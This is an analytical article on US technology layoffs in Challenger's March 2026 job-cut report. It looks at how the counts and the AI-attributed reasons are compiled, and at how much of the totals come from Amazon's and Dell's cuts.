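# US technology layoffs in Challenger's March 2026 report, the sector's highest first quarter since 2023

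## What the Challenger report counts and what it found in March 2026

The Challenger report is a monthly tally of the job cuts that US-based employers announce. Its publisher, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, is an outplacement firm, which employers pay to help laid-off staff find new work. The firm's 2 April 2026 release, *Layoffs Rise 25% to 60,620 in March* (2026), reported that US technology companies had announced 18,720 job cuts in March and 52,050 in the first quarter, the highest first-quarter total since 2023. It also listed artificial intelligence as the top reason employers across all industries gave for March's cuts.

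Bloomberg Government's *US Job-Cut Announcements in Tech Keep Rising With AI Adoption* (2026) linked the two findings in its headline that morning. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer and usual spokesman, linked them in two ways, through company budgets and through AI doing the work. "Companies are shifting budgets toward AI investments at the expense of jobs," he said, adding that in technology companies AI is actually replacing roles because it can do coding work. Both claims concern a small number of companies. Amazon's 16,000 cuts in January, Block's 4,000 in February and the 11,000 that the firm took from Dell's annual filing in March total 31,000, or about 60% of the quarter's technology cuts.

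### How a plan becomes a figure

James E. Challenger founded the firm in Chicago in 1966, and its table of quarterly job cuts goes back to 1989. The firm sells services to employers who are laying people off, and a widely quoted layoff count is good publicity for it, so the press quotations deserve some care. The totals are easier to check because they are based on public material, and anyone can look up the large announcements.

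According to CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, Challenger's research department works from sources such as public statements and government filings. CME Group (2026), an exchange operator that carries the Challenger figures in its calendar of economic releases, describes the source more narrowly as mass layoff data from state departments of labor. That would mean WARN notices, which US law requires larger employers to file before a mass layoff or plant closing. CME Group's description can't be complete, because Dell's cuts entered the March count from an annual filing, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) discusses a hospital case using a union's press release and a newspaper article. Both examples are consistent with CFO Dive's description.

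The department collects job-cut plans, and there are fewer of them than the totals might suggest. The *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) counted nearly 450 individual plans in October 2025 and roughly 350 in March 2025. Those plans covered 153,074 and 275,240 job cuts, or about 340 per plan in October and nearly 790 in March. With so few plans, a handful of employers can double or halve a month's total. The total fell from 108,435 in January 2026 to 48,307 in February.

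Challenger then assigns each plan an industry, a state and a reason. It sorts employers into 30 industries, and Technology is separate from Telecommunications, Electronics and FinTech (financial technology). Those three categories had 5,351 cuts in the first quarter of 2026, so including them would have raised the technology total only from 52,050 to about 57,400. The definition mattered more in May, when FinTech alone had 5,731 cuts.

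Challenger assigns cuts to the state where the layoff occurs or where the company has its headquarters, depending on what the announcement gives. If a company cuts staff in a dozen places but publishes a single number, all the cuts can therefore be counted in its home state. The same plan also counts toward the totals by industry and by reason. In January, according to figures derived from the firm's *Layoffs Plunge 55% to 48,307 in February* (2026), transportation employers announced 31,243 cuts, Georgia had about 31,400, and "Contract Loss" accounted for about 30,800. One very large plan probably explains all three numbers.

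The reason is the most delicate of the three labels, because Challenger bases it on what the employer said. The July release gives two examples. Visa described a 7% cut as part of a drive for efficiency, with AI changing how its people work, and Challenger filed the cuts under Artificial Intelligence. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing positions in utilization review after adopting software from Datavant. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, which hospital leaders called misleading. Datavant advertises its AI tools, but the hospital had not made clear which product it was using, so Challenger filed the 12 cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". It uses that category when an employer gives new technology as the main reason and alludes to AI without tying the cuts to it.

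Although twelve jobs is a trivial number, the same category held 20,219 cuts in 2025, and it shows how much the counts depend on employers' choice of words. In the first half of that year, CFO Dive reported, technology-related factors such as automation accounted for about 20,000 cuts, while employers explicitly attributed only 75 to AI. Andy Challenger suspected at the time that some AI cuts were being recorded under "technological update". By the end of December, the AI count for 2025 stood at 54,836. Part of that jump may well reflect what companies were doing with the technology, but part surely reflects what they had become willing to announce. When the July figures came out in August 2026, Andy Challenger said that naming AI in a layoff announcement can win over investors and put off employees, and that companies' messaging had "swung from hedging to aggressively citing it". An AI-attributed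 cut records an employer's explanation, which doesn't establish that AI now does the work.

### What the count can and can't capture

An announced job cut is a statement of intent. CME Group points out that the positions may be unfilled or only planned, that the cuts may take weeks or months, and that some may never happen if circumstances change. The data also don't separate people a company dismisses from people who leave and aren't replaced. In notes to its tables, Challenger says some reductions will come from workers who accept early retirement or other offers to leave. It lists "Voluntary Severance/Buyouts" as a separate reason, with 361 cuts in March and 9,295 in April.

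The timing is even less precise, because Challenger records the announced figure at once even when an employer gives a range or plans cuts over several years. Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to the firm's account of that month in *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). Some of the workers in such a count will still have their jobs in 2029. The consumer products sector's total for announced job cuts that November was its highest for any month since at least 2012.

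The count can also be too low. CME Group notes that it misses jobs a company cuts in small batches over a long period. Layoffs are also left out, at least initially, when no number is available. Challenger's March release mentions that Oracle had reportedly begun layoffs late that month but had not given a total.

Challenger does not seasonally adjust its figures, and announcements have a strong seasonal pattern. From 1989 to 2025, employers announced an average of 207,756 cuts in the first quarter and 181,307 in the second. Many cuts announced in January were decided at the end of the previous year. Differences between February and March, or between the fourth quarter and the first, partly reflect this pattern, so it is safer to compare a quarter with the same quarter of earlier years.

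Econbrowser's *Layoff Announcements* (2026) tested whether the announcements help predict actual layoffs. It used Challenger's quarterly totals, removed the seasonal pattern with the Census Bureau's standard software, and left out the pandemic. It then ran a Granger causality test to see whether past announcements improve a forecast of layoffs and discharges in JOLTS, the government's survey of job openings and labor turnover, beyond what past JOLTS figures can do alone. The test rejected the hypothesis that announcements add nothing at the 1% level. That is decent evidence that the report, despite its gaps, has some value as an early signal for the economy as a whole. I would not extend the result to technology, which the test did not examine separately and where three companies can dominate a quarter's total.

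Challenger occasionally makes arithmetic errors, including one in its AI total. The PDF of the March release gives 107,094 as the number of cuts for which employers have cited AI since 2023, but the web version, the firm's *Challenger Report* (2026) for March, gives 99,470. The difference of 7,624 is exactly the AI count for January 2026, so someone seems to have added January twice. The lower figure is correct, and the June and July totals build on it. The technology totals are consistent from February to July, with each equal to the previous total plus that month's cuts.

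### The first-quarter technology total

The first-quarter total of 52,050 cuts consists of 22,291 in January, 11,039 in February and 18,720 in March. The table's figures for earlier first quarters come from the March 2026 release and from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Jump in March 2024 to Highest Total Since January 2023* (2024). The shares were calculated by division.

| First quarter | Technology cuts | Cuts in all industries | Technology's share |
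|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 102,391 | 270,416 | 38% |
| 2024 | 42,442 | 257,254 | 16% |
| 2025 | 37,097 | 497,052 | 7% |
| 2026 | 52,050 | 217,362 | 24% |

Technology layoffs in the first quarter of 2026 were the highest for that quarter since 2023, but the comparison covers only two other years. The total was 23% higher than in the first quarter of 2024 and 40% higher than in the same quarter of 2025. It was about half the first-quarter total for 2023.

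Almost all of the first quarter's increase of 14,953 technology cuts over 2025 came in January, the month of Amazon's announcement. January 2026 had 14,803 more cuts than January 2025, February had 3,515 fewer than a year earlier, and March had 3,665 more. Bloomberg's "keep rising" is fair for March alone, which was 24% above March 2025, but the quarter does not look like a steady increase.

The much larger wave of layoffs in 2023 followed heavy hiring by technology companies during the pandemic. Newsweek (2024) still described the sector's cuts in early 2024 as a recalibration after the COVID hiring spree. Employers rarely cited AI then. Challenger began tracking it as a separate reason in 2023, and the totals in the firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) imply only about 17,000 AI-attributed cuts across all industries in 2023 and 2024 combined. Employers may have avoided mentioning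 AI, as they apparently did in early 2025. Even so, the sector's first-quarter cuts in 2023 were twice those of 2026 with almost no mention of AI, so a high count alone should be treated cautiously as evidence of AI's effects.

Layoffs.fyi, a website that logs layoffs at technology companies, gave higher first-quarter totals for 2026 than Challenger, ranging from about 70,000 to 92,000 depending on the date. It covers companies worldwide, while Challenger covers US-based employers. It also keeps adding layoffs to a quarter after the quarter ends, as news of them comes in, so its first-quarter total changed between early April and the summer. Challenger does not revise past months, and its July release still lists 60,620 for March. A layoff that began in March without a stated number of job cuts would presumably be counted in whichever later month the number appeared. Neither source is wrong,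 but comparing a Layoffs.fyi total for 2026 with a Challenger total for 2025 would show a surge that never happened.

### All industries, and the reasons employers gave

Employers outside technology announced relatively few job cuts in the first quarter. Across all industries, employers announced 217,362 cuts, down 56% from the first quarter of 2025 and the lowest first-quarter total since 2022, when they announced 55,696.

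Most of that drop came from fewer federal government cuts. In early 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was cutting the federal workforce, and Challenger recorded 279,445 government cuts in the first quarter, 216,915 of them in March. In the first quarter of 2026 it recorded 2,270. Excluding government, the first-quarter totals were nearly equal, at 217,607 cuts in 2025 and 215,092 in 2026. CME Group also excluded government cuts from the January to April totals and concluded that the underlying pace was similar in both years.

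With technology also excluded, the rest of the private economy (including non-profits and education) announced about 10% fewer cuts than a year earlier, so technology went against the general trend. Transportation, with 32,241 cuts, and health care, with 23,520, did too, and both had their highest first quarters on record. The overall first-quarter total of 217,362 was the lowest since 2022 but still about 5% above the average first quarter since 1989.

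The March release sorts the cuts by reason as follows, again for all industries.

| Cited reason | March 2026 | First quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence | 15,341 | 27,645 |
| Closing | 13,931 | 37,405 |
| Restructuring | 8,726 | 37,916 |
| Market/Economic Conditions | 6,597 | 45,103 |
| Cost-Cutting | 6,514 | 15,982 |
| Acquisition/Merger | 3,693 | 7,534 |
| Contract Loss | 401 | 31,817 |
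| All other reasons | 5,417 | 13,960 |
| Total | 60,620 | 217,362 |

AI accounted for a quarter of the job cuts in March, 1,410 more than closings, a category that includes closed stores, units and departments. If one medium-sized layoff plan had been classified differently, closings would have ranked ahead of AI. From January through March, AI ranked fifth, with 13% of cuts, well behind market and economic conditions.

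The categories also overlap. A company that closes a department, restructures around AI and wants to save money could give any of three reasons, and Challenger has to decide where to count the jobs. The release doesn't break the reasons down by industry either, so it doesn't show how many of the 15,341 cuts attributed to AI across all industries were among the 18,720 technology cuts made for any reason. The number is probably large, because Andy Challenger said later in the year that technology was the main industry citing AI and that such cuts had been limited elsewhere. The exact number for March depends on how Challenger classified the cuts at a few big employers, above all Dell.

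### The rest of 2026

Andy Challenger's firm predicted in the March release that more technology layoffs were likely, and they came at once. The sector announced 33,361 cuts in April, according to the firm's *Challenger Report* (2026) for April, and 38,242 in May, according to *AI Drives May Cuts to 97,006, Highest May Total Since 2020* (2026). Those two months together exceeded the whole first quarter by more than a third. The May figure was the sector's highest since August 2024, when it announced 39,563. (In the same release Andy Challenger calls May the steepest month since early 2023, which the firm's own August 2024 number contradicts.)

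| Month of 2026 | Technology cuts | Year to date | Same point in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 22,291 | 22,291 | 7,488 |
| February | 11,039 | 33,330 | 22,042 |
| March | 18,720 | 52,050 | 37,097 |
| April | 33,361 | 85,411 | 64,118 |
| May | 38,242 | 123,653 | 74,716 |
| June | 15,503 | 139,156 | 76,214 |
| July | 9,867 | 149,023 | 89,251 |
| November | 6,949 | 178,450 | 153,536 |

*June Layoffs Cool to 45,849, Down 53% From May* (2026) reports 15,503 technology cuts, which brought the sector's second-quarter total to 87,106. That is two-thirds more than in the first quarter and more than double the total for the second quarter of 2025. Cuts announced across the economy usually fall between the first quarter and the second, so the season can't explain the increase. In 2026 they rose by 4% overall because of technology, while the other industries together announced about 16% fewer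 cuts than in the first quarter.

The sector also closed the gap with 2023. Its cuts for the year were half the total at the same point in 2023 at the end of March, and three-quarters at the end of April (85,411 against 113,944). By the end of October they had reached 171,501, while Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Job Cut Report October 2024* (2024) puts the figure for January to October 2023 at 158,513. The 2026 total therefore overtook that of 2023 between the end of April and the end of October. Layoffs in 2023 surged at the start of the year and then tailed off, whereas the 2026 surge came in April and May, after the March report and the headlines about it.

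Technology layoffs slowed after June. The sector announced 39,294 cuts from July to November, about half as many as in the same months of 2025. It announced 6,103 in August, its lowest month of the year to that point according to CME Group, and 6,949 in November, 44% fewer than in November 2025. The year-to-date total was 83% higher than a year earlier in June, but only 16% higher by November. The total of 178,450 through November still exceeds the 155,445 that CME Group gives for all of 2025, and it makes up 26% of the 692,510 cuts that employers in all industries had announced by then.

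January's 22,291 remained the sector's third-highest month of the year, behind only May and April, and Amazon alone accounted for about 16,000 of it.

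## Amazon's 16,000 job cuts in January

Amazon's 16,000 job cuts, announced on 28 January 2026, accounted for 72% of that month's technology cuts and 31% of the first quarter's. Without them, the sector's first-quarter total falls from 52,050 to 36,050, slightly below the 37,097 of a year earlier, and is no longer the highest since 2023. The January total falls to 6,291, against 7,488 in January 2025. These comparisons are a little unfair because the earlier totals still include their own large layoffs.

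### What Amazon announced

Beth Galetti, Amazon's senior vice president for human resources, told employees that the cuts would affect about 16,000 roles, in a message the company also published (Amazon, 2026). She did not break the number down by job or country. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) described them as corporate jobs worldwide, meaning office staff rather than the warehouse workers who make up most of Amazon's workforce. The cuts affected teams in cloud computing, retail, human resources and media, according to Dabo (2026).

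Challenger counts job cuts by US-based employers, and its technology total includes all 16,000 of Amazon's cuts, though some of those jobs were presumably outside the United States.

Amazon gave most affected US employees 90 days to look for another role at the company; the period varied abroad. Those who didn't find one, or chose not to look, would get severance pay, outplacement services and, where applicable, health insurance. Because employees could stay by changing roles, fewer than 16,000 people may have left Amazon. The 90 days ran until late April, so many of the US employees counted in January's figure could still have been on the payroll when Challenger published its first-quarter total on 2 April.

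Galetti presented the January cuts as the second part of a reorganization. In a message published by Amazon (2025) in October, she had announced a reduction of about 14,000 corporate roles on nearly the same terms. She explained in January that many teams had settled their changes in October, while others had only just finished. DW therefore treated the two rounds as one move to cut about 30,000 corporate jobs. If the slower teams had also finished in October, all 30,000 cuts would have counted toward 2025, and technology's first quarter of 2026 would have looked unremarkable.

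The total of 30,000 is rough. Galetti called the 14,000 an "overall reduction" that allowed for hiring in some areas, so it appears to be a net figure. The 16,000 appears to be a gross figure, because she gave it as the number of roles affected and said separately that Amazon would keep hiring in areas it considered strategic.

### How the explanation changed

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised the prospect of a smaller corporate workforce well before either round of layoffs. In a June 2025 memo to staff, which Amazon published, he wrote that the company had built or was building more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications. He expected a great deal from AI agents, software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. He wrote that Amazon would need fewer people in some existing jobs and more in other kinds of jobs. He found the eventual outcome hard to predict, but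 expected efficiency gains from AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" over the next few years. The forecast included no number and only a loose date, so almost any later layoff would be consistent with it.

By October, Amazon was putting less emphasis on AI. Galetti attributed the 14,000 cuts mainly to bureaucracy, too many layers of management and a wish to shift resources toward Amazon's "biggest bets". She mentioned AI only when explaining why a company that was doing well would cut jobs. She argued that AI was letting companies innovate much faster, so Amazon had to be leaner to keep up, but she did not claim that AI could now do the work of the people who were leaving.

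Amazon spokesperson Kelly Nantel said that AI was "not the reason behind the vast majority of reductions", according to techyes' *Amazon job layoffs 2025 ai*, a repost of a news article. She gave no specifics, and her wording does not rule out that AI caused some of the cuts. On an earnings call on 30 October, Jassy said the decision was "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", but "culture", AfroTech reported. Fortune (2025) reported that on the same call he also spoke of a technological transformation that required companies to be lean.

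Jassy's two statements are consistent. In June he was forecasting the next few years, while in October he was explaining one particular cut, and his words "right now" left open the possibility that the forecast would come true later. But if one takes Jassy at his word, the October remark rules out the common reading that the layoffs were the forecast coming true.

Galetti did not mention AI in her January message. She repeated that Amazon was reducing layers, increasing "ownership" (roughly, giving teams more responsibility for their own decisions) and removing bureaucracy. Her closest reference to technology was a remark that the world was changing faster than ever.

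CIO Dive noted in October 2025 that Jassy had ordered a reduction in management layers nearly a year earlier, so the policy predates his AI memo. That doesn't prove that the policy caused the layoffs, but it makes Amazon's management-layer explanation harder to dismiss as an excuse invented for the press.

Andy Challenger largely accepted Amazon's denial that AI was behind the cuts. In the firm's January release, he noted that Jassy, like many chief executives, had said AI would lead to job losses in the coming years, but that this cut seemed to have more to do with overhiring and the removal of management layers. He added that it was difficult to say how much AI was affecting layoffs, and that the market seemed to be rewarding companies that mentioned it. Amazon sells AI services, so it had more reason than most companies to attribute the cuts to AI. This makes its denial somewhat more credible,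 though a company also has good reasons not to tell its remaining staff that software replaced their colleagues.

Challenger's figures by reason support that judgment. The firm attributed only 7,624 January cuts across all industries to AI, fewer than half of Amazon's 16,000, so it can't have filed the whole Amazon plan there. The 12,738 cuts attributed to closings were also too few. The plan must have gone under restructuring (20,044 cuts) or market and economic conditions (28,392), and restructuring is the natural fit for a company removing layers of management. A good part of January's AI count probably came from the chemical maker Dow, which cited AI and automation. The AI total that made headlines in April therefore excludes the quarter's largest technology layoff.

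### Testing the explanations against headcount

If Amazon hired too many people during the pandemic, its corporate headcount should have climbed steeply after 2019 and then fallen back. Its total workforce of more than 1.5 million doesn't show whether this happened, because changes in warehouse staffing hide changes in corporate staffing. Press reports give two figures for corporate staff alone, both from near the end of the period. Iyer (2025), in *Amazon to cut 14,000 corporate jobs*, gives more than 360,000 in October 2024. Prosper Show's *Amazon to Cut Corporate Jobs* (2025), a trade event's summary of the news, gives about 350,000 a year later.

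Iyer's number probably covers only the United States, because it is part of a total of nearly 1.2 million employees, far short of Amazon's worldwide workforce. The two figures therefore aren't directly comparable, and the difference of 10,000 shouldn't be read as a decline. Neither figure goes back to 2019, so they can't show how fast corporate staff grew during the pandemic or how many of those hires were excessive.

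Based on the later figure of 350,000 corporate employees, the October cuts were 4% of Amazon's corporate workforce, and the two rounds together were nearly 9%. Had nothing else changed, Amazon would have had around 320,000 corporate employees left.

Amazon's record of earlier layoffs is better evidence for overhiring. Iyer counts 22,000 job cuts in 2022. Chain Store Age lists smaller rounds after that: several hundred jobs at Prime Video and Amazon MGM Studios in January 2024, hundreds in the cloud division that April, and about 200 in the North American stores group in January 2025. Amazon therefore began shrinking its corporate staff when generative AI tools had barely reached the market, years before Jassy's memo.

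Pandemic overhiring may explain why Amazon had more people than it wanted, but not why it acted on this in late 2025. By January 2026 that hiring was several years old, and Amazon had already made one large correction. Management layers help explain the timing. A company can close a project in a week, but the extra managers it added during a boom tend to stay until someone reorganizes the teams beneath them.

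If Amazon was targeting management layers, managers should make up an unusually large share of the people who left. AfroTech reported that the October cuts largely hit middle management, but evidence from Washington state, where Amazon has its headquarters, suggests otherwise. An earlier 2026 GeekWire article, linked in *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs* (Schlosser, 2026), put more than half of nearly 2,200 Amazon cuts there in core product and engineering roles, though some of those people may have been engineering managers. Even so, a reader of Galetti's messages would not have expected so many of the cuts to fall on product and engineering staff.

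Those engineering cuts are also what one would expect if AI coding tools were replacing programmers, as Andy Challenger said of technology companies in April. But any broad cut at a company with so many engineers would include them, so they are weak evidence for or against that explanation. AI-related layoffs would not have been unusual in the industry by then. Fortune cited a survey in which Goldman Sachs investment bankers reported that 11% of their corporate clients were cutting staff because of AI, including about a third of clients in technology, media and telecommunications. Those figures are bankers' impressions of their clients and are not evidence about Amazon in particular. Amazon's headcount can't identify the cause either, because it would be 320,000 whatever the reason for the cuts. It would be more useful to know whether Amazon later refilled the same kinds of jobs.

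Jassy's claim that finances did not drive the cuts is believable if he meant that Amazon did not need the savings to stay profitable. Its net income for the third quarter of 2025 was $21.2 billion, up from $15.3 billion a year earlier, according to World Footwear. The claim is much less believable if he meant that money played no part. Amazon was increasing its spending on AI at the time, and Galetti had written two days before the call about moving resources to the company's biggest bets.

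Of the proposed explanations for this layoff, excess management left over from the hiring boom fits the record best, though the Washington job titles are the main evidence against it. A wish to free money for AI has less support, mainly from Amazon's October message. Direct replacement by AI has the least.

### The cuts at UPS

Amazon also had an indirect effect on January's total. Wallace (2026), in *The job market was already ‘slim pickings’*, reported for CNN that UPS had announced plans to cut up to 30,000 jobs, which its executives tied to the company's ongoing wind-down of deliveries for Amazon.

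Challenger counted the UPS cuts at their upper limit of 30,000. It listed them under Transportation by industry and "Contract Loss" by reason, and under Georgia by state because UPS has its headquarters in Atlanta. The totals for those three categories were nearly identical that month because of this one plan. The technology figure includes none of the 30,000 jobs, although the parcels UPS was giving up came from a technology company.

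Semafor's *US layoffs in January hit highest monthly record since 2009* (2026) held Amazon directly or indirectly responsible for more than 40% of January's cuts. The percentage is right, since Amazon's 16,000 cuts and UPS's 30,000 make up 42% of the 108,435 total. However, Semafor gives the UPS figure as 16,000, apparently repeating Amazon's, which would lower the share to 30%. Amazon's responsibility for the UPS cuts is harder to defend, because Blumenfeld describes UPS as the company that severed ties with Amazon, which makes those cuts a result of UPS's own choice of customers.

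Someone also still has to deliver the parcels. If Amazon's own delivery network or another carrier takes them over, new jobs there could offset some of those lost at UPS. Challenger's job-cut total would not reflect those new jobs, because it counts only cuts. The UPS plan is still a loss for the workers affected.

### Smaller rounds later in 2026

In January, Galetti anticipated that employees would ask whether Amazon planned to announce broad cuts every few months. "That's not our plan," she wrote, but she added that every team would continue to make adjustments. In July, Amazon confirmed layoffs in its artificial general intelligence unit, which works on AI that could match people across most kinds of work. It did not disclose how many people lost their jobs, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon announces layoffs in artificial general intelligence group* (2026). Schlosser reported 121 cuts in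 Washington state at the end of August.

A larger round came on 7 October, during one of Amazon's big sales events. Amazon confirmed what it called a small number of cuts, mainly in Stores, the unit that runs its shopping website. A person familiar with the matter put the number at fewer than 1,000, according to Reuters' *Amazon Makes Fresh Job Cuts, Mainly in Retail Division* (2026). *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that the employees were in the United States, India and the United Kingdom. In a statement that did not mention AI, a spokesperson said Amazon had adjusted parts of Stores because the new structure would help it deliver on its priorities.

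Bishop (2026), in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*, reports that the teams that lost staff included customer service, support for the independent merchants who sell on Amazon, and retail engineering. In his June 2025 memo, Jassy had named the first two as areas where Amazon was already using generative AI. The company had rebuilt its customer service chatbot with it, and nearly half a million merchants were using AI tools to create their product listings. The workforce reduction that Jassy forecast would be expected to appear first in those teams. The overlap is only suggestive, since Amazon did not say how many jobs each team lost or what the people in them had been doing.

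Later that month, Amazon cut about 250 more jobs in its devices and services unit (Quasim, 2026, *Amazon cuts 250 jobs in devices unit*).

The next round came on 1 December, during the annual conference of Amazon's cloud division. It affected teams working on Kindle, books, Amazon Business and human resources (Betz, 2026, *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*). Amazon again gave no total. Reuters' source said fewer than 1,000, while GeekWire reported a few hundred, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026). *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again* (James, 2026) put the losses in the stores team at about 300.

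Amazon neither blamed AI for the December cuts on the record nor ruled it out as a cause, though some coverage said it had denied AI was behind them. Grace L. (2026), in *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame*, reports such a denial but quotes nobody at Amazon making it. Spokesperson Brad Glasser's statement, carried in KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026), closely follows October's, saying that Amazon had adjusted parts of its teams to help it deliver on its priorities. EconoTimes more cautiously reports only that Amazon has not said AI directly caused the cuts.

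Grace L. also reports that the 1 December cuts were part of a round Amazon had already announced. That seems to be a mix-up, and the cuts look like a new round. In KIRO 7's account, the remark about previously announced cuts follows a description of a separate November WARN notice, which covered 95 jobs in Washington state.

The layoff rounds since July with known numbers total fewer than 2,400 jobs even at their upper limits, about 15% of January's figure. If AI had begun to take over corporate work at Amazon on a large scale during 2026, one might have expected layoffs to grow, but they shrank. This is not strong evidence, because a company can also reduce its staff by leaving vacancies unfilled, which it doesn't need to announce.

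## Dell's 11,000 job cuts, counted from an annual filing

Most of March's 18,720 technology job cuts came from Dell, the Texas maker of PCs and servers. Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed them to a workforce reduction in Dell's latest annual filing but did not give a number. Dell Technologies' *Form 10-K* (2026), filed on 16 March, lists about 97,000 employees on 30 January 2026. A year earlier Dell had about 108,000, according to Reuters' *Dell's workforce drops 10% in fiscal 2025*. The 11,000 job cuts are the difference between the two headcounts.

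Challenger's figures by state suggest that it counted roughly 11,000 job cuts for Dell. Texas, where Dell is based and where Challenger would normally list the company's cuts, had 15,793 cuts in March, after 1,560 in January and February combined. The calculations below assume that Challenger counted 11,000 for Dell.

### What the change in headcount measures

The net decline in Dell's headcount is the number of people who left during the year, for any reason, minus the number it hired. Dell attributes the decline to cost-cutting measures that included "employee reorganizations" and "limitation of external hiring". Shibu (2026), in *Dell Shrunk Its Workforce By 10% for the Third Year*, concluded that Dell had relied on hiring freezes and reorganizations instead of mass layoffs, and the article's headline ends "Without Layoffs".

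Dell has not said how many of the 11,000 job cuts were layoffs. Layoffs could exceed 11,000 if the company was also hiring elsewhere. Dell recorded $569 million in severance costs for the year, or about $52,000 for each of the 11,000 if all of them had received it. CRN's *Dell Technologies Layoffs Hit Sales, ‘New Logo’ Acquisitions Team* quotes a former employee on one round of layoffs in 2025, who said that the sales team that pursued new corporate customers was almost entirely gone and that Dell had found other work for only a small share of the team's staff.

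Some of the people in the count may not have lost their jobs. Dell completed the sale of Secureworks, a cybersecurity subsidiary, on 3 February 2025, three days after the date of the earlier headcount, so Secureworks employees presumably dropped out of Dell's total because of the sale. Both headcounts are also approximate. If Dell rounds to the nearest thousand, the true decline could be from 10,000 to 12,000.

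The headcount is probably worldwide, since Dell operates in more than 170 countries and has more floor space abroad (10 million square feet) than in the United States (8.2 million). If so, many of the cuts that Challenger apparently listed under Texas would have been in other states or countries.

The timing is a bigger problem for the quarterly total. Dell's financial year began in February 2025, so only its last month, January 2026, falls in the quarter to which Challenger assigned the cuts. If the workforce shrank at an even pace, about 900 of the 11,000 jobs went in that quarter and about 1,800 went in February and March 2025, part of the quarter used for comparison. Readers of the Challenger report could easily miss this. Quinn (2026), in *Tech Layoffs Jump 40% in Q1’26 as AI Fever Spikes*, wrote that Dell had cut 11,000 employees "so far this year".

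### Three years of similar declines

Dell had reported almost the same decline in each of the two previous years. CRN's *Dell Has Reduced Its Workforce By 27 Percent* gives the following figures from the company's filings.

| End of financial year | Employees | Change over the year | Severance costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 133,000 | | |
| February 2024 | 120,000 | −13,000 | $648 million |
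| January 2025 | 108,000 | −12,000 | $693 million |
| January 2026 | 97,000 | −11,000 | $569 million |

The decline began with weak PC sales. In February 2023 Dell announced 6,650 job cuts as demand plunged, according to Fortune's *Dell job cuts* (2023). By August 2024 Dell was cutting some sales jobs and adding others as it reorganized around AI, according to CRN's *Dell Cuts Jobs, Restructures To Become ‘A Leaner Company’ For AI Era*.

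Dell lost about 10% of its workforce in each of the three years, and the number of jobs lost fell slightly each time. If AI had been taking over a growing share of the work, one might expect the decline to have sped up as the tools improved. A steady 10% looks more like a cost target, although Dell may have reached it in different ways each year.

### The first quarter without Dell

Dell accounts for 59% of March's technology cuts. Without Dell, the month's technology total is 7,720, about half the 15,055 of March 2025. Excluding Dell also reduces the February-to-March rise in cuts across all industries, which gave the release its headline, from 25% to 3%.

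Without Dell's 11,000 cuts, the first-quarter technology total would fall from 52,050 to 41,050. The increase from the first quarter of 2025 would be 11% instead of the published 40%. The total would also be 3% below the 42,442 cuts in the first quarter of 2024, so the quarter would no longer be the highest since 2023.

Removing a large employer from one year only is normally unfair, as it was with Amazon, but Dell is different because its workforce shrank just as much in the earlier years and Challenger apparently did not count those declines in full. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Federal Cuts Dominate March Total* (2025) lists only 4,244 cuts in Texas for March 2025, when Dell reported its decline of 12,000. It lists 12,692 for the whole first quarter of 2024, too few to include a decline of 13,000. Challenger could have assigned the cuts to a different state, which would be an exception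 to its usual rule, or counted them in a later month, which would put them outside the first quarter.

The comparison can therefore either exclude Dell's cuts from 2026 or include them in the other years too. Including them could count some cuts twice, because the 13,000 jobs Dell lost in the year to February 2024 include the 6,650 cuts it announced in February 2023. Challenger had probably counted those already, so the last row of the table leaves them out.

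| Treatment of Dell | First quarter 2024 | First quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 42,442 | 37,097 | 52,050 |
| Removed from 2026 | 42,442 | 37,097 | 41,050 |
| Full declines added to 2024 and 2025 | 55,442 | 49,097 | 52,050 |
| Same, without the 6,650 cuts from 2023 | 48,792 | 49,097 | 52,050 |

The large increase over 2025 falls to 11% if Dell is removed and to 6% if Dell is added to both years.

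"Highest since 2023" is correct for the published totals, but it depends on how Dell's cuts are counted. The first quarter of 2024 is higher in two of the three adjusted rows and lower in the third. Challenger may have made a smaller entry for Dell in 2024. An entry of about 6,000, for the jobs Dell had cut beyond those already announced, would fit the Texas figure and put 2026 ahead again in every row. Technology layoffs in the two quarters were too close for the ranking to mean much.

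### The reason Challenger probably recorded

Challenger has not said which reason it recorded for Dell's cuts, either in the PDF of its March release or in the web version by Blumenfeld. In the March table of reasons, only Artificial Intelligence (15,341 cuts) and closings (13,931) were large enough to contain a single entry of 11,000.

Challenger more likely counted Dell's cuts under AI than under closings. Dell cited reorganizations and hiring limits, which do not suggest a closed unit. The monthly figures also fit AI better. Closings accounted for 12,738 cuts in January and, by subtraction, 10,736 in February, so March's 13,931 looks ordinary. If Dell made up 11,000 of March's total, closings at all other employers would have fallen below 3,000. Cuts attributed to AI rose from 4,680 in February to 15,341 in March. Without 11,000 from Dell, the March figure would be 4,341, close to February's.

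This is an inference, and it would be wrong if Challenger recorded the cuts differently. "Restructuring" and "Cost-Cutting", with 8,726 and 6,514 cuts, best fit Dell's wording. Neither could hold all 11,000, but Challenger could have split the jobs between them. It could also have entered a smaller number under restructuring, but that fits less well with the release, which describes the technology total as consisting "primarily" of Dell's reduction. If "primarily" means more than half of the 18,720 total, Dell's share would be at least 9,361, which is more than the entire restructuring category.

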